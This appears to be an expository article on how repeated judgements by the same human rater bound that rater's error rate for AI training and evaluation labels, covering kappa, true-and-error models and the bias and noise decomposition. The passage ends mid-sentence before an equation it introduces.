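# Test–retest and intra-rater consistency as bounds on human evaluator error

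## What asking the same question twice measures

Test–retest consistency is the degree to which a person gives the same answer when judging the same thing on two occasions. Researchers in physiotherapy and speech pathology often report it. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers use people's judgements to train and test AI systems. A rater might compare two chatbot responses to a question on Monday and prefer response A, then compare the same two responses on Thursday and prefer response B. If one response is better, the rater was wrong on one of the two days, and an observer can know this without knowing which response is better.

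In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. The chatbot wrote one answer with stored facts about the participant and the other without them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons.

Choices like these feed a reward model, a program that learns from human comparisons to score responses. Developers use the scores to select a chatbot's answers or to train it towards higher-scoring ones. The same choices can also test automatic evaluators, which the study rated by how often they predicted what participants had picked. But nobody can count the raters' own mistakes directly, because the question "which of these would you rather receive?" has no answer key. Repeating a question gives indirect evidence.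 If the question has one right answer, a rater who changes their answer must have been wrong at least once, so the rate of such changes sets a minimum on the error rate.

An *item* is what a rater judges, such as one response or one pair of responses. A *presentation* is one occasion on which a rater sees an item and answers. The *self-disagreement rate*, d, is the share of repeated items on which the same rater gives a different answer the second time. The *between-rater disagreement rate* is the share of items on which two raters give different answers. Much of the literature uses "annotator", "coder" or "observer" for rater, "intra-annotator agreement" for consistency within one person, and "inter-annotator agreement" for consistency between people.

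Raters answer in one of two main formats. In a *pairwise* format, the rater says which of two responses is better, with or without the option of a tie. In a *graded* format, the rater scores responses on a scale, usually one at a time. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) calls these relative and absolute annotation. The format affects what counts as a changed answer. Participants in the memory study chose among five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", but the researchers compared only which side they chose, so a move from "A much better" to "A slightly better" still counted as agreement. If agreement had required the same option both times, d would have been the same or higher.

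Raters' disagreement with themselves and with each other should be measured separately. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, notes that comparisons between coders pick up each coder's own inconsistency as well as differences in how coders read the material or the instructions. Two people who want different things from a chatbot can disagree on every pair of responses even if each gives the same answers every time. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, propose interpreting the two measures together. If raters are consistent with themselves but differ from one another, the item is probably subjective. If they are inconsistent and also disagree with one another, it is probably ambiguous or hard, or the raters were careless. The idea is sensible, but in the paper's own small test, two researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward,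 and the labels did not explain the agreement rates.

### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest way to summarize two sets of answers is percent agreement, the number of matching answers divided by the number of items. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of responses, one longer and one shorter in each pair, on Monday and again on Thursday. The counts below come from a worked example in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), where they describe two coders sorting utterances. The arithmetic is the same for one rater on two days.

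| | Thursday: longer | Thursday: shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: longer | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Monday: shorter | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The answers match on 20 + 50 = 70 pairs. Percent agreement is 0.70 and d is 0.30.

Some of those matches would turn up even if the rater never read the responses. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, gives the basic cases. Random answers spread evenly over two categories match half the time, and over four categories a quarter of the time. If random answers fall into one of two categories 95% of the time, they match on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²). Kappa corrects for this:

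κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the observed share of matching answers (A for agreement, not for response A) and P(E) is the share expected by chance. In the table, the rater picked the longer response for 30% of pairs on Monday and 40% on Thursday. If the two days' answers were independent, the rater would pick the longer response both times for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the pairs and the shorter one both times for 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. So P(E) is 0.54, and κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

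Correcting for chance agreement can change the result drastically. In *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, Artstein (2012) imagines two psychiatrists who assess 1,000 patients. Both call 990 of them normal, and each calls five of the remaining ten paranoid, with no overlap. They agree on 99% of patients, but their kappa is slightly below zero, since the data contain no evidence that either can recognise paranoia.

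For this reason Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, describe percent agreement as "flawed in nearly all important respects". They also criticize kappa because it calculates chance agreement from each observer's own habits, so a systematic difference between two observers can raise the coefficient. The equivalent for a single rater is drift, such as the growing preference for longer responses in the table. Scott's pi, an older coefficient that pools both sets of answers before calculating chance agreement, is 0.341 in this example, while kappa is 0.348. The drift therefore makes little difference here, though a larger one could matter.

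These objections apply to using percent agreement to compare studies. Percent agreement is still the right number for setting a minimum on errors. When two answers to a question with one right answer contradict each other, at least one is wrong, however likely they were to match by chance. By contrast, converting a kappa of 0.35 into a count of contradictions also requires knowing P(E). Kappa is more useful as a warning that some matches may be two guesses that happened to coincide.

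### The same answer and the right answer

Reliability means getting the same answer again. Validity means getting the right one. Krippendorff's scheme divides the ground more finely, into three properties:

- *Stability* is the consistency of one coder over time.
- *Reproducibility*, which Krippendorff also calls replicability, is the degree to which different coders, working independently from the same instructions, produce the same data.
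- *Accuracy* is the match between the coding and a trusted standard.

Asking the same person the same question twice measures stability. Krippendorff ranks stability as the weakest of three kinds of evidence for reliability and accuracy, meaning agreement with a trusted standard, as the strongest, but adds that such standards are rarely available. Where one exists, there is little reason to pay people to code the material, except on a small sample to check their accuracy.

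*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how similar chatbot answers are, illustrates the three properties. Eight annotators rated the similarity of paired responses from 1 to 5, so the format is graded even though each item is a pair. Three annotators scored each of the 90 main pairs, which allowed the researchers to compare annotators. Each annotator also scored three of their own pairs a second time, with the two responses swapped, and two "catch" pairs of identical responses, for which the only defensible score is 5. Only the catch pairs have an answer key, and they are so easy that they test little beyond attention.

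Artstein uses thermometers to illustrate the difference between reliability and validity. A mercury thermometer that repeats its readings to within 0.1 °C is more reliable than an infrared one that repeats them to within 0.4 °C, but if it is badly calibrated, it will give nearly the same wrong temperature every time. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be objectively wrong. One person judging the same item twice can likewise bring the same prejudice both times. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) compares two rounds of human annotation of 50 research papers with two rounds by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI model. The model was more consistent between rounds than the people were, but the paper warns against concluding that it was more accurate, since a model can reproduce the same bias on every run.

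Therefore, if the items have right answers, frequent self-contradiction shows that a rater is often wrong, but a perfectly consistent rater could still have any error rate.

### Whether there is a right answer

That condition is the *fixed-correct-answer* assumption. We assume the item has one right answer, which is the same every time the rater sees it. How safe this assumption is depends on what the rater has to judge.

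Inferring rater error from inconsistent answers is safest for a factual check. One response in the similarity study defines a linear graph, in the mathematical sense of points joined by lines, as a graph in which every point has exactly two connections. Its example is five points in a row, where the two end points have only one connection each. The definition doesn't fit the example, and that is true each time the rater is asked, so a rater who answers once that it fits and once that it doesn't has made exactly one mistake.

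Errors are harder to identify in judgements of quality made under written guidelines. The response with the faulty definition comes from the Infinity-Chat dataset, where 25 annotators had already given it a mean quality rating of 3.92 out of 5, against 3.20 for a rival response with the correct definition. Whether they were in error depends on how much weight their instructions gave to correctness. Annotators can disagree even when the guidelines are careful. Those in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* had a written description of every point on the scale and three worked examples, yet the three who scored this pair for overall similarity gave it 3, 1 and 2.

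Artstein and Poesio write that in such cases either some of the annotators are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. The same applies to one rater who gives a pair a 3 and later a 1. At least one of those scores is a mistake if the guidelines allow only one answer, but if they allow both, the change is evidence of loose guidelines and not of rater error. James (2026) makes a similar point in *Counting on Consensus*, that agreement between raters can be low because the material is ambiguous. So a researcher who treats d as evidence of error has to argue that the guidelines allow only one answer, because the repeated judgements alone cannot establish that.

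Personal preference is the hardest case. Nobody else can tell the participants in the memory study which answer they would rather receive, so "error" can only mean a departure from the rater's own settled view. A switch from A to B is not necessarily an error. The rater may have had a settled preference and misreported it once. The two responses may have been too close for the rater to have a settled preference, which would fit the finding that participants repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones. Or the rater may have changed their mind between the two ratings, in which case both answers were right when given.

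In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and write down their reasons. In a second round, the annotators read everyone's reasons, including their own, and said which made sense. A label counted as an error if no annotator approved any reason they themselves had written for it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reuses these judgements, treats the annotator's later verdict as an "individual ground truth" rather than a single truth for everyone. This suits questions on which people may legitimately differ. But each annotator reviewed their own work only once, so the data cannot be used to tell a considered verdict from another inconsistent judgement. The review was also not a blind repeat, because the annotators had just read their colleagues' arguments.

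### How seldom researchers measure it

Most published work on human labels doesn't measure whether annotators agree with themselves. In September 2022 Abercrombie and colleagues searched for papers that did in the Anthology of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main archive of research on language processing by computer. The searches returned 138 publications, of which 56 remained after the team removed duplicates and papers that did not qualify. More than half of the 56 concerned machine translation. The archive held more than 80,000 papers, so the 56 made up about 0.07% of it. The team concedes in *Consistency is Key* that the measure is irrelevant to many of those papers, so this fraction overstates the neglect, but the number of papers that report the measure is still very small.

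Cost is probably part of the reason. Amidei complains that test–retest studies take time and money, because annotators are paid to judge the same items again. Tradition may also matter. Computational linguists took kappa from content analysis, where Hayes and Krippendorff recommend agreement between observers as the strongest kind of reliability that researchers can feasibly test. A team that follows this advice will hire a second annotator before it asks the first to repeat any judgments. It will then know how often its annotators differ, but not how much of that difference would remain if each of them were consistent.

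## Why a changed answer sets a minimum error rate

Suppose a rater reads 100 chatbot answers on Monday and marks whether each one contains a factual error. On Thursday the rater marks the same 100 again without seeing Monday's marks, and 32 of the marks are different. Each answer either contains a factual error or doesn't, so the rater was right on one day and wrong on the other for each of those 32 answers. At least 32 of the rater's 200 judgements, or 16%, were therefore wrong.

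The other 68 items may contain more mistakes. If the rater missed the same false date on both days, the two marks match and both are wrong. The true error rate could therefore be well above 16%, but it can't be lower.

### Counting the wrong answers

The *error rate*, e, is the share of judgements that differ from the correct answer, averaged over the presentations. The *repeated-error rate*, s, is the share of items that the rater gets wrong in the same way both times. When an item has two possible answers, a pair of judgements can turn out in four ways:

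| First answer | Second answer | Match? | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | yes | 0 |
| right | wrong | no | 1 |
| wrong | right | no | 1 |
| wrong | wrong | yes | 2 |

Two wrong answers always match here, because with two options there is only one way to be wrong. So each changed item adds one wrong answer to the total and each repeated error adds two. The average item has d + 2s wrong answers over the two presentations, and dividing by two gives

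e = d/2 + s

Since s can't be negative, e ≥ d/2.

*Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026) proves the same identity in its appendix, for a system scored against labels that may be wrong. The measured error is lower than the true error whenever the system shares more than half of the labels' mistakes. Likewise, if we score a rater's Thursday answers against their Monday answers, and more than half of Monday's mistakes come back on Thursday, d is smaller than Thursday's error rate. We therefore can't use d as an estimate of e, because it can be too high or too low, but half of d is a safe minimum.

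With three or more options, a rater can also move from one wrong answer to another. In the three-way task of *VariErr NLI*, for example, a rater might answer "contradicts" and later "neither" when the right label is "follows", making two mistakes on one changed item. Write w for the share of items on which both answers are wrong and different. Then e = d/2 + w/2 + s, so e ≥ d/2 still holds.

### Why consistency gives no useful upper limit

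Repeated errors can only occur on items where the two answers match, so s is at most 1 − d. For two options this puts a ceiling on the error rate as well as a floor:

d/2 ≤ e ≤ 1 − d/2

For the rater who changed 32 marks, the possible error rate ranges from 16% to 84%. This range widens as raters become more consistent. A rater who changes every answer is wrong exactly half the time, while the error rate of one who never changes an answer could be anything from 0% to 100%.

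We can't use any statistic computed from the pattern of repeats to distinguish a rater with an error rate of 20% from one with an error rate of 80%. If we swap "contains an error" and "doesn't" in all 200 marks, the rater is exactly as consistent on each item, but every right answer is now wrong. Ruling out the 80% rate takes outside knowledge, such as a few items with known answers. With three or more options, even the ceiling of 1 − d/2 no longer holds, since both answers to a changed item may be wrong.

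### More than two presentations

The counting argument extends to any number of presentations. If a rater sees an item five times and answers A, A, B, A, B, at most three of those answers can be right, because A and B can't both be correct. At least two of the five are wrong, and if B or some third option is the right answer, more are. Averaged over items:

e ≥ 1 − (average share of the most common answer)

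When an evaluator judges each item twice, the most common answer has a share of 1 if the answer stayed the same and ½ if it changed, so the rule again gives a minimum error rate of d/2.

Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2013), in *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, use the two-option version of the rule, which they credit to Smyth. Their annotators marked features such as landslides in satellite images and blood vessels in medical images, and each pixel counts as an item that either belongs to the feature or doesn't. For each pixel, they take the share of annotators who marked it or the share who left it blank, whichever is smaller, and then average these shares over all pixels. The resulting minimum error rate is zero when everyone agrees and 50% when every pixel splits the group evenly. Smyth suggested 10% as the highest acceptable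 value for experimental data. A single rater who judges each item twice reaches that value by changing 20% of answers. The rule also applies to different annotators, as in this study, because it only requires that each pixel have one right answer.

With two options, a third presentation does not raise the minimum error rate. Whenever three answers are not all the same, two of the three pairs disagree and one answer in three is in the minority, so the minimum is still half the average disagreement between pairs of presentations. The minimum does not rise until the fourth presentation. A rater who flips a coin for every item is wrong half the time, but the minimum would average only 25% with two or three presentations, 31% with four and 38% with ten.

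### Independent repeats

The rater in the opening example reaches the 16% minimum only if s is zero, meaning that the rater repeated none of Monday's mistakes on Thursday. This is unlikely, because someone who makes mistakes on 16% of items should get a few of them wrong twice by chance alone.

To allow for this, we need the assumption of *independent repeats*, that for a given rater and item the second answer does not depend on the first. We also need the rater's chance of error on each item to be the same on both days. Suppose for now that this chance is e for every item. The rater changes their answer by being wrong and then right, or right and then wrong, so

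d = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

This is a quadratic equation, and for d of at most 0.5 its smaller solution is

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

For d = 0.32 the square root is 0.6 and e is 0.20. With a 20% chance of error each time, the rater should get 64 of the 100 items right twice, change their answer on 32 and get 4 wrong twice. The changed answers include 32 wrong judgements and the 4 items wrong twice add 8, which makes 40 out of 200, or 20%. So 32 changed answers imply an error rate of at least 16% if we assume only that each item has one right answer, and at least 20% if we also assume that the repeats are independent.

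It is still "at least" because real items differ in difficulty. If the chance of error, p, varies from item to item, then d is the average of 2p(1 − p), which works out as

d = 2e(1 − e) − 2 × (variance of p)

Variation in difficulty lowers d without lowering e, so a rater facing mixed items makes more mistakes than the formula indicates. Four invented raters, all with independent repeats, show how far apart the true rates can be:

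| Rater | d | s | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 20% chance of error on every item | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Guesses on 64 items, knows the other 36 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Guesses on 64 items, is always wrong on the other 36 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Has an 80% chance of error on every item | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The larger solution of the quadratic is 0.80. A rater with independent repeats and d = 0.32 must have an error rate from 0.20 to 0.80.

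*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out a mistake in an earlier paper on classifiers that label items as one of two types. Two classifiers may make errors independently within each type, but if their error rates differ between types, the share of all items that both get wrong is not the product of their average error rates. The earlier paper multiplied the averages, so its solution for the error rates was incorrect.

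For any number of options there is a weaker formula. On an item where the chance of error is p, the rater gives the right answer twice with probability (1 − p)², and two right answers always match. Matches therefore make up at least the average of (1 − p)², which is never less than (1 − e)². So 1 − d ≥ (1 − e)², and

e ≥ 1 − √(1 − d)

This minimum is lower than the two-option one because it allows for the possibility that wrong answers never coincide.

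| d | d/2 | Independent repeats, any number of options | Independent repeats, two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| 0.20 | 10.0% | 10.6% | 11.3% |
| 0.32 | 16.0% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| 0.40 | 20.0% | 22.5% | 27.6% |
| 0.50 | 25.0% | 29.3% | 50.0% |

The extra assumption is hardly worth making for fairly consistent raters, but it matters when d is high. At d = 0.50, it changes the conclusion from "wrong at least a quarter of the time" to "no better than a coin flip".

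Half of d is a minimum for the 200 judgements the rater made, while the independent-repeats formulas concern underlying probabilities, which 100 items measure only roughly. With 32 changes in 100, the usual 95% interval for the underlying d runs from about 0.24 to 0.42, so the 20% figure could be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

A rater who remembers Monday's answer and repeats it changes fewer answers than an independent rater would, which lowers the minimum error rate but leaves it valid. The minimum may be too high if a rater changes answers more often than an independent rater would, for example because they take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

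Smyth, Fayyad and colleagues used the same assumption in a fuller model. In *Inferring Ground Truth from Subjective Labelling of Venus Images*, planetary geologists marked small volcanoes on radar images and sorted them into five types by how clearly their features showed. Even the same geologist could produce different lists at different times. The model assumes that one labeller labels the same image patches repeatedly, and that the labels for a patch are independent once its true type is known. It estimates how often the labeller gives each label to each true type, so the error rate can differ between types. Smyth and colleagues, however, ran it on labels from four geologists, who together had picked out 269 possible volcanoes.

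### Two raters are not one rater twice

The square-root formulas don't work for two different people who each judged the items once, which is the data most datasets have, since few include repeats. If one rater is right on every item and the other is wrong on 32% of them, they disagree on 32% of items, so d is 0.32, and their average error rate is 16%. The two-option formula gives a minimum of 20% and the general one gives 17.5%, which are both too high. Only d/2, which gives 16% here, is a safe minimum for two different raters.

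The derivation fails for the two raters because it assumes that the chance of error on each item is the same both times. A single rater can also violate this assumption. Someone who makes no mistakes when fresh on Monday but gets 32% of items wrong when tired on Thursday has the same record as the two raters. The assumption can fail even when the overall error rate stays the same. A rater who gets items 1 to 16 of 100 wrong on Monday and items 17 to 32 wrong on Thursday has an error rate of 16% on both days, and d is again 0.32. Pooling several raters is harmless as long as we compare each rater only with themselves.

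A result in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) comes close to this trap. The paper set out to show that some models label text more accurately than the average human annotator, even where nobody knows the right labels, so it needed a ceiling on human accuracy. It proved that annotators' average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement, provided that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. The average agreement has to include each annotator paired with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement. In the example of the perfect and the imperfect rater, it is (1 + 1 + 0.68 + 0.68)/4 = 0.84, so average accuracy is at most 91.7% and average error is at least 8.3%. This bound is true but weaker than the 16% we get from simple counting.

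Xu and colleagues also give an approximate ceiling that leaves out the self-pairs. For these two raters it is √0.68, or 82.5%, although their actual average accuracy is 84%. A model that was 83% accurate could then be judged better than the average human when it was slightly worse. They prove that the two ceilings converge as the number of annotators grows, so the approximation is reasonable for a large group, but for a pair it can be wrong even when every assumption of the theorem holds.

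### Raw disagreement, not kappa

These formulas all use d. To use a published kappa, we first convert it with d = (1 − κ)(1 − P(E)), and the result depends heavily on P(E). Suppose κ is 0.36. If the rater uses both answers equally often, P(E) is 0.5, d is 0.32 and at least 16% of judgements are wrong. If the rater gives one of the answers 95% of the time, P(E) is 0.905, d is about 0.06 and the minimum is about 3%. Different kappas can also give the same minimum. A rater with d = 0.32 who answers "no error" 80% of the time on both days has a kappa of zero, and the minimum is still 16%.

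The minimum error rate holds even if some of a rater's repeated answers match by chance, which is what kappa corrects for. Chance matches can only hide mistakes, which is one reason e may exceed d/2. Estimating how many mistakes they hide requires modeling the errors on each item, as the independent-repeats formulas do, whereas kappa estimates chance agreement from how often the rater gives each answer overall. *Consistency is Key* reports raw percentages as its primary measure of self-agreement and puts kappa in an appendix, which suits the calculation of a minimum error rate better than the reverse.

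### True-and-error models

Psychologists who study choices between gambles have used this kind of arithmetic for decades to find out whether people's preferences break the rules of a theory or people just make occasional errors. *Individual true and error model* traces the approach to work by Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971. In the model it describes, a person has a set of true preferences at any given time but may answer against them. Each choice has its own probability of error, between 0 and 0.5.

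Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) give the clearest account for a single person in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*. They include two versions of the same choice in one block of trials, mixed in with many other questions, and treat reversals within the block as error. If both versions have the same error rate e, a person reverses with probability 2e(1 − e). Their example uses 32% reversals, which gives e = 0.2.

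One of their test questions has a nearly objective right answer. Gamble G pays $96 with a 90% chance, $14 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 5% chance. Gamble F pays $96 with an 85% chance, $90 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 10% chance. For any sum, G is at least as likely as F to pay that much or more, and for some sums it is more likely, so nobody who wants more money has a reason to choose F. The second version of the question changes the amounts slightly and puts the better gamble in the other position.

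Birnbaum and Bahra then work through four invented participants, each with 20 blocks:

| Participant | Chose the worse gamble twice | Once | Never | Estimated e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 2 blocks | 9 | 9 | 0.34 |
| Joe | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.11 |
| Jill | 13 | 6 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Jake | 2 | 16 | 2 | model fails |

Jane chose the worse gamble in 13 of 40 questions and Joe in 12, but their patterns of answers differ. Jane reverses her choice within a block so often that chance alone should produce about two blocks in which she chooses the worse gamble both times (0.34² × 20), and she has two. Her data are therefore consistent with a true preference for the better gamble in every block. Joe rarely reverses, so chance would almost never produce the four such blocks he has. The model estimates that he truly preferred the worse gamble in 24% of blocks.

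Under the model, Jill truly preferred the worse gamble throughout and made errors at a rate of 0.19, where an "error" means choosing the better gamble. Measured against the answer key, however, she was wrong on 32 of 40 questions, or 80%, which is close to the larger solution of the quadratic. In these models, "true" refers to the person's own settled preference, whether or not it is correct. The researchers can therefore limit e to less than one half, because a preference that someone acts against most of the time is hardly their preference. This limit turns a minimum into an estimate, but nothing justifies it for factual questions, since a rater can be wrong about a fact most of the time. Jill's case is realistic, as most of the real participants, two groups of undergraduates, also systematically preferred worse gambles of this kind once the analysis had allowed for random error.

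Unlike a single formula for all items, the models can give each question its own error rate, which accounts for unequal difficulty. For the rater who guesses on 64 items and knows the other 36, enough repeats of each item would show reversals half the time on the 64 and never on the rest. The formula then gives error rates of 0.5 and 0, which average to the correct 0.32 across all 100 items. Applied to all the items together, it gives 0.20. Estimating separate rates requires many more presentations. For *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) had 220 people judge every problem four times, and fitted a version with two error terms for each problem.

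The data can also contradict a true-and-error model. Random slips should cause as many switches from F to G as from G to F, and fewer than half of all answers should change. Jake changed his answer in 16 of 20 blocks, 14 times in the same direction, which contradicts both predictions. Anyone with repeated labels can easily run the same check. In the earlier example of a rater who compared a longer and a shorter response in 100 pairs, 20 choices moved towards the longer response and 10 towards the shorter. Chance produces a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, so this result would justify a closer look but not discarding the model.

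### When a changed answer is not a mistake

The argument so far assumes that each item has one fixed correct answer. If an item has two acceptable answers, a rater can switch between them and be right both times. The rule for spotting errors in *VariErr NLI* allows for this by letting one item keep several labels. The minimum is easy to correct once someone identifies such items, but that can't be done from the repeated ratings alone. If 10 of the 32 changed marks are switches between two acceptable answers, only 22 contradictions remain and the minimum drops from 16% to 11%.

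Near-ties cause the same problem in preference data. Suppose the rater who guesses on 64 items and knows the other 36 is comparing pairs of responses with no tie option. If the 64 pairs are real ties, neither choice is wrong, so the rater has made no mistakes, but d is still 0.32.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show that asking raters the same question twice can distinguish some causes of disagreement but not others. Suppose a crowd splits evenly between responses A and B. Half the people might always prefer A and half always prefer B, everyone might waver, or nobody might have a preference and the forced choice makes them all pick at random. One answer per person looks the same in all three cases. Asking each person twice identifies the stable split, because nobody changes their answer. In the other two cases people change their answers half the time,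 and no number of such pairs of answers can distinguish wavering from indifference unless raters can also decline to choose. Saravanan and colleagues prove that forced-choice answers, repeats and the option to abstain are together enough to determine all three quantities in their model: the average preference, the stable disagreement between people and the share of non-choices. Their proof also relies on independent repeats, and they tested it only on synthetic data.

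*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes that developers duplicate some samples in a preference dataset and make annotators' contracts depend on how often their two labels agree. In its analysis, this can work better than checking labels against an expert's if self-agreement is informative enough about an annotator's care. Self-agreement can be less informative and still work better for close pairs, where agreement with an expert reveals little about care. But if even careful annotators pick at random between two equally good responses, such a contract would penalize them for being indifferent, and they could avoid the penalty by always choosing the longer response.

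When a rater changes their mind about a fact, such as whether a date is correct, one of the two answers must be wrong, so the minimum error rate still holds. But a rater who has come to prefer shorter answers can change their rating without making a mistake. True-and-error models handle this by letting true preferences change between blocks and counting only reversals within a block as errors. Birnbaum and Bahra suggest that Joe may have learned to avoid the worse gamble as the study went on. If a study presents an item only once on Monday and once on Thursday, slips and changes of mind look identical. Separating them takes two presentations in each session, far enough apart that the rater doesn't just remember the first answer.

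Sometimes the correct answer changes between the two ratings. *Consistency is Key* mentions the #MeToo and Black Lives Matter movements as events that may have shifted a whole population's values, and a comment that raters reasonably judged inoffensive before such a shift may be offensive after it. More often, the project's managers rewrite the guidelines. If the old version told raters to ignore length and the new one tells them to penalize padding, a rater who follows both correctly will change some answers without making a mistake. On items whose correct answer changed, a rater who gives the same answer twice must have been wrong at least once, and a researcher who compares labels across the two versions would count those mistakes as consistency.

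## Minimum error for scores on a scale

The self-disagreement rate d counts all changed scores equally, whether they moved by one point or by ninety. But the size of a change also gives some information about the size of the errors.

Suppose a rater gives a response 60 out of 100 on Monday and 80 on Thursday. If the right score is 70, both scores are wrong by 10 points. If it is 60, Monday's score is right and Thursday's is wrong by 20. If it is 95, the scores are wrong by 35 and 15. The average error is 10 points in the first two cases and 25 in the third. Whatever the right score is, the average error is at least 10 points, which is half the difference between the two scores.

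### Absolute and squared error

Write x₁ and x₂ for the two scores and t for the right score. On a number line, going from x₁ to x₂ directly is never longer than going by way of t:

|x₁ − x₂| ≤ |x₁ − t| + |x₂ − t|

The right-hand side is the sum of the two absolute errors, so their average is at least |x₁ − x₂|/2. The average equals this minimum whenever the right score lies between the two scores or equals one of them.

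Squared error gives large mistakes more weight, so that one miss of 20 points counts as much as four misses of 10. Let m be the midpoint of the two scores and h half the difference between them, so that the scores are m + h and m − h. Then the average squared error is

((m + h − t)² + (m − h − t)²) / 2 = (m − t)² + h²

Since the first term can't be negative and h² is a quarter of the squared difference between the scores, the average squared error is at least (x₁ − x₂)²/4. For scores of 60 and 80, this minimum is 100. The root-mean-square error is then again at least 10 points, but now it equals 10 only if the right score is exactly 70. Both rules also hold for averages over many items.

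One rater in a chatbot preference dataset scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. This is an extreme example, because Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found it among repeated scores that differed by at least 15 points. Whatever the right score is, the rater's mean absolute error on this exchange is at least 30 points. The mean is smallest if the right score is 50, which gives errors of 40, 0 and 50. Any other right score would be closer to one of the three ratings but further from the other two. If the right score were at the bottom of the scale, the mean absolute error would be about 53.

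The mean squared error is smallest if the correct score is the mean, 53.3. The squared errors are then about 1,878, 11 and 2,178, which average 1,356, so the root-mean-square error is at least 36.8.

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that the rater had any real preference about a routine greeting. If there is no right score, 30 points isn't an error in the usual sense, but it is still the smallest average distance between the rater's answers and any single number a developer might use to represent them.

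In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators repeated 24 ratings of overall similarity on a five-point scale. They gave the same score 16 times and moved by one point 8 times. The mean absolute change was 0.33 points, so the mean absolute error was at least half that, or 0.17. The changes were smaller for form (0.25) and meaning (0.21), which gives minimum errors of about 0.13 and 0.10.

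The mean squared change for overall similarity was also 0.33, because every change was 0 or 1, so the minimum mean squared error is a quarter of that, 0.083. This minimum allows the right score to be 3.5 when an annotator answered 3 once and 4 once. If right scores have to be whole numbers, at best one score in such a pair is correct and the other is off by a point, which doubles the minimum to 0.17, or a root-mean-square error of 0.41 points. Rounding also hides some variation, since an annotator whose impression moved from 3.1 to 3.4 would have answered 3 both times.

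### Bias, noise and independent repeats

If a rater could judge one item a great many times, the scores would scatter around some average, μ. Their variance, σ², is the average squared distance from μ. We can split each error into two parts, x − t = (x − μ) + (μ − t), and square it. When we average over all the repeats, the cross term disappears because the distances above and below μ cancel out. This leaves

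mean squared error = (μ − t)² + σ²

The first term is squared bias, the part of the error that remains in the rater's average. The second is variance, which some authors write as noise squared. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, an interview with Nesterak, Kahneman calls the equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it puts noise on an equal footing with bias. Slides from the National Academies illustrate this with two sets of estimates, one with a bias of 3.16 and no noise, the other with noise of 3.16 and no bias. Both have a mean squared error of 10. Repeating the judgements would reveal all the error in the noisy set but none in the biased one.

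When repeat scores are independent, the average squared difference between two scores is 2σ², because each score contributes σ². Half the mean squared difference therefore estimates σ². The expected squared error is σ² plus the squared bias, so it is at least σ².

This minimum is twice what we get if we don't assume independence, which is a quarter of the mean squared difference. The lower figure allows for the right score being exactly midway between the two scores the rater gave. Under independence, that midpoint varies by chance and is usually some way from μ. The gap between the two minimums narrows with more presentations. If we have n scores per item and don't assume independence, the minimum is (n − 1)/(2n) times the mean squared difference between pairs of scores, which is a quarter for two presentations, a third for three and close to a half for many.

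For the greeting, the squared differences are 1,600, 2,500 and 8,100, which average 4,067. A third of that is the 1,356 we found above. Half is 2,033, so under independence the estimated minimum for the root-mean-square error rises from 36.8 to about 45 points. The 45 is much less certain than the 36.8, because three scores give only a very rough estimate of a variance, while the 36.8 is calculated directly from the scores the rater gave.

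As with choices, the stronger rule can fail for a particular pair of raters. Suppose one rater always scores 2 points too high and another always scores 2 points too low. They differ by 4 on every item, so half the squared difference is 8, but their average squared error is 4. The quarter rule gives the correct minimum of 4.

### Which kinds of noise a retest finds

Kahneman wrote *Noise* (2021) with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The book is mainly about organisations whose employees should be interchangeable, such as insurance underwriters. It divides the variation between their judgements into parts, which *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article for cancer specialists, and a commentary by three judgement researchers both set out. *Precision in the Face of Noise* gives the first equation:

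system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise comes from differences in overall severity. One cancer specialist may consistently outline larger areas for radiation treatment than another. Pattern noise comes from differences in how people respond to particular cases. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, quote the book's second equation:

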